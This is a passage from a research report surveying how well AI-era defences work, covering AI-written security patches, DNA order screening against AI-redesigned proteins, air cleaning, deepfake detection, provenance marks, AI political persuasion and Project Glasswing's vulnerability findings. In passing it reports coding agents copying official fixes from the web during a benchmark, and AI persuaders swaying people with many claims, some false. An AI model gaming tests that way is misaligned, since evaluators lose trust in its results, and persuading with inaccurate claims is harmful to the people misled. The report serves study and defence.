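Zhang and colleagues ran standard tools on the 63 planted flaws to see how hard they were. Fuzzing, which feeds a program slightly altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of them without any help from AI. When given an input that caused the crash, a simple AI agent repaired 31 flaws, and Claude Code, Anthropic's off-the-shelf coding agent, repaired 33. The contest systems also found flaws that fuzzing couldn't reach, mostly where an input had to satisfy complicated rules before the program would process it.

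Zhang and colleagues think that a system that reliably applied only the standard techniques would have finished in the top three. Most of the finalists weren't reliable. One version of Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed the systems that came second and third. Even the winning system silently failed on every task involving one Java library. Much of the remaining work is thus ordinary engineering, which is a reason to expect more effort to bring results.

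All seven teams published their code, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *OSS-CRS* that the systems remained largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Each system depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which no longer existed. The contest had no category for ease of installation, so the teams had little reason to work on it. Chin and colleagues built a framework for running such systems locally and moved the winning system into it, where that system found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects.

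### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

Programmers usually test a security patch by replaying the attack that revealed the flaw and then running the program's existing tests. A patch can pass both and still leave the program open to a slightly different attack, or break a function that the tests don't cover.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives an example from PHP, a programming language that many websites use. PHP's range function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed if one endpoint was an empty list. PHP's developers fixed this by correcting how the function distinguishes text from other input. A more defensive patch could make the function return an error when the endpoints are of different kinds. This also stops the crash and passes the existing tests. But PHP is meant to accept a number at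 one end and a numeral stored as text at the other. The defensive patch rejects this, so a website that relied on that combination would break after the update.

To catch such mistakes, Le and colleagues used the tests that the original developers had written for their own repairs. They tried AI agents on 112 real flaws. With Claude Sonnet 4.0, the oldest model they tested, 78% of the patches stopped the crash and 44% passed the developers' tests. With Claude Opus 4.7, the newest, the figures were 90% and 61%. The gap between the two rates narrowed only from 34 percentage points to 30. A reasonable patch may fail the developers' tests because it handles some unusual input differently from the official patch.

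Expert reviewers can allow for such differences. When Zhang and colleagues had experts read the patches that had passed all the automated checks, the experts judged 38% of Claude Code's patches to be wrong. For the two highest-scoring contest systems, 16 to 21% of submitted patches were wrong. The more accurate contest systems tended to check each patch against several attacks, attack the patched program for a few minutes, or have an AI model criticise the patch.

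The winning team, Team Atlanta, tested newer agents on the same 63 flaws in February 2026. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) compares ten combinations of agent and model. The best combination repaired about 45 flaws correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model. About 20% of the patches that passed the team's automated checks were wrong. The agents had an easier job than the contest systems, because they received an input that triggered each crash and didn't have to find the flaws. Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, because its members had to review all 630 patches by hand.

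Team Atlanta found 145 patches that passed every automated check but were wrong. The most common fault, found in 55 patches, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. In another 38, the agent removed the symptom but not the cause, for instance by enlarging a block of memory without correcting the miscalculation that caused the overrun. In 28, the agent added a safety check that was too weak. They then asked an AI model to choose between patches from several agents. With three candidates for each flaw, the chosen patches were usually at least as good as those of the best single agent, perhaps because a wrong patch is easier to recognise next to a right one.

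#### Letting an attacker try again

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested software repairs against an AI agent that could adapt its attacks to each patch, which a fixed set of attacks can't do. A second agent wrote the patches. Once a patch blocked the first attack, the attacking agent studied the patched program and looked for another way to exploit the same flaw. If it succeeded, the new attack became an additional test for the next patch. This went on for up to four rounds.

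They ran the procedure on 101 publicly known flaws. In 41 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original attack. Some of these new attacks may have been minor variations on the old one, because the system checked that they worked but not how different they were. To test the final patches, the researchers wrote separate attacks that neither agent saw. Patches from a single attempt blocked an average of 78% of them, and patches that had gone through the contest with the attacker blocked 85%. The contest raised the average cost per flaw from $0.45 to $2.09.

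Human programmers make the same kind of mistake. For 40 of the 101 flaws, Iranmanesh and colleagues also found attacks that still worked after the official, human-written repair. One flaw, in a library for unpacking archives, let a malicious archive write files outside its own folder. The 2016 repair checked only that the destination began with the folder's name, so it still allowed writes to a neighbouring folder whose longer name began the same way. The developers fixed this in 2025. An AI patch that fails a strict test may therefore be no worse than the repair the maintainers would have released.

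The table shows how often patches failed a stricter check after passing an easier one. It includes a result from *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) on ordinary bugs.

| Source | Patches that passed the easier check | Stricter check | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 53 by Claude Code with a 2025 model | Expert review | 38% |
| Team Atlanta | Those by the best agent of early 2026 | Expert review | about 20% |
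| Le and colleagues | 101 by an agent using Opus 4.7 | Developers' own tests | 33% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | 99 by an agent using Haiku 4.5 | Renewed attack by an AI agent | 41% |
| *Patch correctness in automated program repair* | 877 for ordinary bugs | All of the developers' tests | 8% |

The rows can't be used to rank AI models, because the flaws, models and checks all differ. Other tests give much worse results. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), only 25% of AI-written security patches were fully correct, and 10% kept the program working but left it insecure. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which studies flaws in applications built on AI models, on average 72% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the functional tests.

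Small details of a test can also change the score. Le and colleagues raised the share of crashes an agent stopped in C and C++ programs from 72% to 92% just by telling it how to build and test the programs. They also caught agents copying the official repair from the web or the project's history. A single percentage therefore means little without the test conditions. The gap between the easier and stricter checks is better evidence because it appears in all of these studies.

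Even experts find some patches hard to judge. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes a manual review of 77 suspicious patches for ordinary bugs, in which the reviewers found 22 wrong and 4 right and couldn't decide about the other 51.

Checking patches also takes far longer than writing them. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in AI fees, while the manual checking took an expert a week. Review is therefore likely to be the limiting step for a volunteer who maintains an open-source project. A tool that sends her ten times as many patches may help very little, and one that catches incorrect patches before she sees them would help more.

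### Screening DNA orders against redesigned proteins

Software that screens DNA orders compares each one with known sequences of concern, such as genes for toxins. AI protein-design tools can propose a protein that may do the same thing as a natural one but has a different sequence, so the software might not recognise it.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested how serious this was. They used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. They did this entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins.

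Before the update, the programs couldn't reliably detect the redesigned sequences, and thousands of variants got through. Wittmann and colleagues then worked with people from across the industry to update the software. The updated programs flagged about 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work like the natural protein. The researchers deployed the updates before publishing, so suppliers could install them before the weakness became widely known.

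The pass criterion is clear, since the software either flags a sequence of concern or doesn't. But the 97% figure depends on a prediction about which variants would work. If the prediction is poor, some variants the programs missed may be harmless, or some the test treated as unimportant may be dangerous. Testing the prediction would require making the proteins in a laboratory, and making the dangerous ones would create the hazard screening is meant to prevent.

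A determined buyer's chance of success could be lower or higher than the 3% that the 97% figure suggests. He would need a variant that works, a way to produce it and the skill to use it, and most people would fail at one of these steps. But the test variants came from researchers who were measuring the software's average performance, and a real attacker would care only about the cases it misses, which could raise his chance.

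False alarms also matter because they add work for suppliers and delay customers' orders. If a supplier receives 100,000 harmless orders a year and an update wrongly flags an extra 0.5% of them, its staff have 500 more orders to investigate. A detection rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, because a program could catch every dangerous sequence by flagging everything.

Because suppliers already had screening software, its developers could protect every company that used it by updating a few programs. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a companion report, Wittmann and colleagues call DNA synthesis a key choke point because it turns a digital design into a physical object. The protection covers only suppliers that screen their orders, and it doesn't cover laboratories that make DNA on their own equipment. James Diggans, one of the study's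 authors, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that the aim is several layers of control, including checks on who buys such equipment.

The update may also become outdated. The test used variants of known proteins, which gave the software something to compare an order with. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert calls it a significant future challenge to predict which entirely new proteins might be dangerous. IDT, a DNA supplier, reports a recommendation to keep testing the software against new redesigned sequences. A funder should therefore expect to pay for repeated tests and updates.

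### Cleaning the air

Unlike screening, cleaning the air doesn't require recognising the threat. One method is far-ultraviolet light, which kills airborne microbes but penetrates human skin much less than ordinary ultraviolet, so the lamps can stay on while people are in the room.

Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, released a steady supply of bacteria into a room-sized chamber ventilated at three air changes an hour. When they switched on five far-UVC lamps, the number of live bacteria in the air fell by 98.4%. Ventilation alone would have needed another 184 air changes an hour to do the same. The lamps stayed within American guidelines for eight-hour skin exposure.

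Older ultraviolet lamps are harmful to look at directly, so hospitals aim them across the room above people's heads. Escombe and colleagues tested this on a ward in Lima, Peru (*Upper-Room Ultraviolet Light and Negative Air Ionization to Prevent Tuberculosis Transmission*, 2009). They piped the ward's air to guinea pigs on the hospital roof. Tuberculosis infected 35% of the animals that breathed untreated air and 9.5% of those that breathed air from the ward when the lamps were on. This is stronger evidence than the chamber test because the bacteria came from patients and the researchers counted infections.

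People are harder to protect than guinea pigs housed on a roof because they move between rooms and can catch an infection in any of them. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four Australian care homes, reported in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care for Older Adults*. The rate of respiratory infections was about 9% lower with the units on, but this difference could be due to chance. A secondary analysis found a statistically significant 12% reduction.

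These results are compatible because the lamps can kill nearly everything in the air of one room while residents go on infecting each other in bedrooms or by touch. But if each infected person would otherwise infect three others on average, a 10% cut in transmission only lowers that to 2.7, so the outbreak keeps growing. Lamps in more rooms might have a much larger effect, but the chamber test couldn't show whether they would.

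### From passing a test to preventing harm

Software repair, DNA screening and air cleaning all do well on two of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules. Testers can largely agree on what counts as success, and researchers have an established technology to improve. But researchers counted sick people only for air cleaning, and the benefit was far smaller than the fall in live bacteria would suggest. They measured blocked attacks for software repair and flagged sequences for DNA screening, so the reduction in actual harm could also be far smaller than those results suggest.

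Errors in software repair are also easier to correct than errors in DNA screening. If 20% of AI-written patches are wrong, a maintainer can reject the ones she recognises and replace the others when someone reports a problem, much as the archive library's developers eventually did. A supplier can't recall dangerous DNA once the buyer has used it. A 3% miss rate in screening may therefore be a stronger reason for a second layer of defence than a 20% error rate in software repair.

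## Controlled tests of deepfake detection, labels and persuasion

When a video of a mayor taking a bribe appears online, a viewer may want to know whether AI made it, where it came from, and whether it should change her vote. These are three separate exposures, because a genuine recording can come from an unknown source, and a genuine clip with a misleading caption can change more votes than a fake. Researchers have therefore tested whether software can recognise AI-generated files, whether a record of a file's history survives copying and uploading, and whether anything makes people harder to persuade.

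### Recognising synthetic files

Researchers often measure a detector by its AUC, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine file. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

Detectors do very well on laboratory-made fakes but can do much worse on fakes found online. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey, lists a detector that scores around 99% on two standard laboratory collections but only 80 to 81% on fakes collected from the internet. The drop can be much larger for audio. In *DetectZoo* (2026), six audio detectors all scored above 97% on a laboratory set. But *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a report from a company that sells detectors, cites a test of eleven academic detectors on social-media recordings in 14 languages. When set to miss fakes at the same rate as they raised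 false alarms, these detectors were wrong 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The Deepfake-Eval-2024 test used deepfakes that people shared on social media during 2024. Open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on this material, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). One likely reason is shortcut learning, as *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) calls it. For example, if every fake in a laboratory collection went through the same compression software, a detector can score well by recognising the compression but fail on a fake compressed differently.

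*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes and suspected deepfakes that had circulated on social media. The best detector from a university or government programme had an AUC of about 75% on images and 74% on videos. Some paid tools did much better on images, and one reached 94% accuracy. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had an AUC of 97% on images and 85% on videos, but web searches may have helped it, because fact-checkers had already discussed some of the files online.

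Video was harder for the commercial tools. About 82% of the videos were fake, so calling every video fake would have been right about 82% of the time. All three commercial tools that Lin and colleagues tested on video were less accurate than that. One had an AUC of 78% but still passed about two thirds of the fake videos as genuine. It ranked the videos fairly well, but its cut-off for calling one fake was too high. An ordinary user can't correct this, because choosing a better cut-off requires files she already knows to be real or fake.

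*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in some of the 36 detectors it compared on 100 deliberately difficult images. Commercial products typically did best, followed by general-purpose AI models and then open-source detectors. But only 21 of the images were genuine, so each false alarm raised a detector's measured false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points.

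#### Why false alarms matter when fakes are rare

A 5% false-alarm rate can make a detector unusable when fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 files are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 5% of the genuine files. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct. A platform that deleted every flagged file would delete more than five genuine files for each fake. The table shows how the share of correct alarms changes if fakes are more common or false alarms are rarer.

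| Share of files that are fake | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 30% | 5% | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A detector that is a poor filter for a social network can therefore still help a fraud team that only examines calls that already look suspicious.

A detector with a much lower false-alarm rate would be useful to the social network too. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and three errors in 4,524 files on a private leaderboard. That would be good enough for many purposes if it held on real calls. But the vendor reported this result itself, and other audio detectors have done far worse outside the laboratory. A bank should measure false alarms on its own recordings before it relies on the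 product.

People aren't a reliable substitute for detectors. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 viewers 18 genuine videos and 18 made with AI. The viewers were right 60% of the time overall, but only 43% on videos AI-generated from a written description. They mistook 36% of the genuine videos for AI. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies and found that accuracy was generally close to chance. People did somewhat better with voices, though only three of the studies tested voices.

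*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) describes an experiment in which three kinds of training each made people better at detecting synthetic faces. The synthetic faces all came from one family of generators, so people who learn to spot its mistakes may be no better at detecting faces from later generators.

### Recording where a file came from

Instead of looking for signs of forgery, a defender can attach provenance data to a file when someone creates it. The main open standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It works roughly like this:

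1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a manifest, which is a set of statements about how it made or changed the file.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents, and includes the hash in the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a company or product.
4. The viewer's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If anyone has altered the manifest or the protected part of the file, the check fails.

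A successful check doesn't prove that the content is true. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that viewers still have to decide whether to trust whoever signed the file. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged scene, or of a screen showing a fake. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, points out that the integrity check leaves out some parts of the file. Young and colleagues think that conventional offline cameras can't provide high-confidence provenance unless their makers build in secure hardware.

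Provenance data's main practical weakness is that it rarely survives ordinary handling. The hash depends on the file's exact contents, so even harmless compression changes it. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) explain in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that resizing a file, taking a screenshot or uploading it to a platform can remove or invalidate the manifest.

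Two other methods can reconnect a file to a lost manifest. An invisible watermark is a slight change to the pixels or sound that encodes an identifier. A decoder can later read the identifier and look up the manifest in a database. A fingerprint is a code calculated from the content without changing the file. It stays nearly the same after small edits, so software can search a registry of known files for a close match.

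| | Signed provenance data | Invisible watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Someone signs the file | Someone marks the file before release | Someone registers the file |
| After compression, resizing or cropping | Usually lost or invalid | Often readable | Often still matches |
| Against an attacker | Easy to remove, hard to forge | Skilled attackers can remove or forge it | Skilled attackers can avoid a match |

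Kazempourradi and colleagues tried both methods of recovering a manifest on the same altered images. At least one method worked on 69% of the copies, and the other 31% lost their history. One family of watermark decoders also reported a mark in 6 to 15% of images that had none, so the researchers recommend checking for a specific expected mark.

Fingerprints become less reliable as the registry grows. If each comparison has a one-in-ten-million chance of a false match, and a registry contains a million images, about one in ten searches for an unregistered image will return someone else's file.

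The watermark tests covered routine handling, but a determined attacker can do more. Young and colleagues cite methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. In the bribery case, the mayor's allies could forge an AI generator's watermark on the genuine video and then invite journalists to check for it.

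#### What a missing mark means

On the open internet, a file without a mark could be either authentic or AI-generated. The camera may not have added a mark, since only some cameras support the standard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most ways of uploading a file remove the manifest. A forger can also use an open-weight model that doesn't mark its output.

Suppose again that 1% of 10,000 files are fake, and that none of the fakes carries valid provenance data. If only 5% of genuine files still carry it when they reach a viewer, 9,405 genuine files and 100 fakes arrive without it. A file without provenance data then has a 1.05% chance of being fake, hardly more than the 1% chance for any file. If 99% of genuine files still carried the data, only 99 would arrive without it, and a file without it would have about a 50% chance of being fake. The usefulness of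 missing provenance data as a sign of fakery therefore depends almost entirely on the share of genuine files that still carry the data when they reach a viewer.

### How well AI persuades

Detection and provenance data are little help against a persuader who doesn't fake anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

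In the first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. The persuader was either a human or an AI system, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows the change in opinion relative to the control group.

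| Human persuaders | Change caused by humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human experts had time to prepare and good reasons to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they could study what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

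In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

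A messaging platform could use this finding by limiting the length and speed of automated replies. But the slowed-down AI still persuaded people about as well as the best human experts, so the limit would remove only AI's lead over those experts. It would also work only on platforms that adopted it and could recognise automated accounts.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, in most cases about ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. A campaign might get round this by talking to voters shortly before an election or repeatedly, but the experiments didn't test either.

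They also tested paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Voters can ignore a stranger's message, so even persuasive AI has to get their attention first. But restricting access to the largest models may not prevent AI persuasion. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues. The study found that developers can tune very small, widely available models to persuade as well as huge proprietary ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

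### Labels, warnings, corrections and notes

Labelling AI-written messages doesn't seem to make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed people policy messages labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or without a label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their opinions, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

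Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label said AI had written them. Both findings can be true, because someone may call an argument unpersuasive and still change her mind. Change in opinion is the better measure for judging a patch.

Warning people beforehand about possible persuasion has worked better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with an AI model instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that developers and users can instruct such models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. It did not significantly reduce general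 trust in AI. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference.

A label identifies the author, while the warning gives people a reason to suspect the argument. That may explain the different results, but the label experiment used written messages and the warning experiments used conversations, so the format may also have affected the results.

The benefit of the warning was small in absolute terms, at about two points on a 100-point scale. Orchinik and Rand measured it straight after the conversation, so it might fade as people get used to seeing the same text. Their paper also hadn't yet been peer reviewed. The hardest part would be getting the warning shown at all, because a campaign that wants to change people's votes won't show it voluntarily. An app or messaging service would have to do so, and it would need to identify the other party as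 an AI model.

Psychologists have tried preparing people for manipulation more generally, an approach they call inoculation. They show people weakened examples of a manipulative technique, such as scapegoating, to help them recognise it later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found protective effects in many contexts, and a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users were shown 90-second videos. A platform can therefore deliver such material on a large scale, but the number of viewers is weak evidence of how much it protected them.

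A defender can also try to correct false beliefs that people already hold. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect persisted two months later. But a 2026 preprint led by Costello reports that AI can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Better conversational AI therefore helps both sides, and the defender must also persuade believers to start the conversation.

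On the social network X, users write corrections called Community Notes, which appear under misleading posts. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reviews evidence that people repost a misleading post less once it has a note and that its author is more likely to delete it. But the notes often appear late. In one large study they took 24 hours on average, while nearly all misleading posts received a debunking reply within two hours. If 80% of a post's reposts happen before the note appears, and the note prevents a third of the rest, it prevents only about 7% of the total.

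The notes also produced no measurable drop in later misleading posts by the users they corrected, according to Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. AI could help write notes faster, which would address the delay.

### Why a bank call is easier to protect than a public debate

Suppose a criminal clones a customer's voice, phones her bank and asks for a transfer. The bank could use a detector, but detectors can raise false alarms and miss unfamiliar fakes. It could instead ignore the voice and send a confirmation request to an app she registered when she opened her account. Even with a perfect imitation, the transfer will then fail unless the criminal also controls her phone.

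This works because the bank and the customer arranged it in advance. The bank can require confirmation for every transfer, so a missing confirmation, unlike a missing mark on a social-media video, is a good reason for refusal. A single decision by the bank covers all its customers, and the bank can measure success by counting fraudulent transfers. Phone companies do something similar when they authenticate a caller's number. An insurer could accept only claim photographs that customers take in its own app, which signs them immediately. Young and colleagues expect provenance tools to be useful inside organisations for purposes such as preventing fraud.

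Authentication doesn't protect a customer who believes the criminal's story and approves the transfer herself. Because the bank controls the payment, it can reduce this risk even while she believes the story. It can hold large payments for a day, which gives her or a relative time to notice the fraud.

Nobody has comparable control over a public debate. Voters haven't registered with a common authority, and if they ignored every unsigned recording, they would miss most genuine evidence, including a whistleblower's video of the mayor. Provenance data could show that a message came from a particular campaign, but a valid signature might not make the message any less persuasive.

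Persuasion also does badly on the testability rule, because it has no agreed harm to count, such as fraudulent transfers in the case of fraud. Orchinik and Rand leave to future research whether their warning also weakens beneficial persuasion.

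## Field evidence from AI-driven vulnerability discovery

In 2026, AI companies and software makers began using AI to search software in real use for vulnerabilities, and they published enough figures to show how much protection this provided. The search went quickly. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for the year by 13 November, and the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

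An entry only shows that someone found a flaw, so these counts don't measure protection.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

CVE-2026-98432 is a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most web servers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains how it works. A computer that opens a connection to a server can include some rarely used options in its first message. Linux stores these options in memory, then releases the memory while another processor in the server may still be reading it. Programmers call this kind of error a use-after-free. An attacker who gets his own data into that memory at the right moment can influence what the server does next. He needs no password, and he can keep trying until the timing works.

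AI has made discovery cheap. The flaw had been in Linux since version 4.4, which came out in 2016, and ten years of human review had missed it before Xinyang Ge at Anthropic reported it. In the same autumn, OpenAI ran an automated search of Linux that produced 2,300 candidate flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them and turned 948 into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,300 per attack. (Those attacks only help someone who already has a foothold on the machine.)

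Next, somebody has to verify that a suspected flaw is real. For this one, Anthropic's model Claude wrote an attack that took full control of a server, which was strong evidence that the flaw was real. Most suspected flaws take more judgement to verify, because a program can contain a real mistake that no attacker could reach.

The finder then tells the developers privately. By convention, details stay secret for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. The number of reports developers can handle limits disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some maintainers of open-source software asked the company to send reports more slowly.

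The repair changed four lines so that Linux now waits for every reader to finish before it releases the memory. Even a short repair takes time, because someone who knows the code has to work out which lines to change and what else depends on them. Anthropic says serious flaws found by its model take two weeks to fix on average. That average probably covers only flaws that already have a patch, which would leave out the slowest cases.

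Linux's developers released the fix in mid-October, but most servers run a version of Linux packaged by a company such as Canonical (which makes Ubuntu) or Red Hat. Each company has to adapt and test the fix for its own versions. On 31 October, both companies still listed their systems as vulnerable. The fix's four changed lines had been public for about two weeks by then, so an attacker could study them before most administrators had anything to install.

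Installation was the last stage and potentially the longest. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection used in Claude's attack, and he saw scans that looked like attempts to find the flaw. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* cites an estimate by the security vendor Tuskira that organisations in general take three to five months to get from a private report of a flaw to an installed fix. Testing alone often takes two to six weeks. Tuskira built this estimate from typical delays at each stage, so it isn't a measurement.

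Without waiting for the repair, administrators could switch off the affected feature or use firewall rules from Red Hat and AlmaLinux that discard any message carrying those options, which almost no legitimate traffic uses. By 6 November Hackaday had seen no mass exploitation, though the reason could be that the flaw is hard to exploit.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic hadn't released to the public because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The project has produced two sets of results, which measure different things.

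The partners searched their own software and found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare, for instance, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Outsiders can't check how many flaws the partners have fixed.

Separately, Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May it had 23,019 candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected flaws counted before review. Adding them to the partners' 10,000 would mix suspicions with findings. The table compares the open-source figures quoted in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) with those Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

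| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Over those 164 days, new reports averaged about 21 a day and new patches about three. At three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

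The backlog is probably smaller than it looks. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may not notice. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, often because maintainers had asked for everything at once, so some of those reports describe no real flaw. Many of the 5,087 reports are also recent.

Candidate vulnerabilities go through human review before they reach maintainers. Six outside security firms have reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, and Anthropic calls this review the rate-limiting step. Review does limit the flow of checked reports, but repair limits protection, because if the firms worked twice as fast, most of the extra reports would join those still unpatched. Tuskira found that maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, so they aren't ignoring the reports.

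#### Do the records add up?

VulnCheck has tracked the project from the start and thinks the results fall short of the publicity. One of its objections is that Anthropic's published dashboard of totals shows more patched flaws than its published ledger, which has an entry for each flaw the company has reported or plans to report. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but 202 in the ledger. By November, the dashboard had 629, while VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 in the ledger.

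The two records show nearly the same number of reported flaws. The dashboard shows 5,087, and the ledger's categories, as listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), add up to 5,083. The records differ on how many flaws have been patched. Slow updating might explain part of the gap, but the dashboard already showed 421 patches in September, and two months later the ledger still had barely half that number. Until Anthropic reconciles the two, the share of reported flaws with a patch could be from 4% to 12%.

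Other objections are weaker. VulnCheck gets a fix rate of less than 1% by dividing the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, most of which nobody has reviewed or asked a maintainer to fix. It also says that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes after September, but the dashboard total rose by 208. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against the dashboard and likewise found part of it sound and part based on a misreading.

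VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed candidates were real, given that the ledger contains 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix. It therefore measures how often the model is right about the code, not how often it gives a maintainer a report worth acting on. After finding many duplicates, Anthropic stopped counting them among its reports, and three of its November totals were lower than October's.

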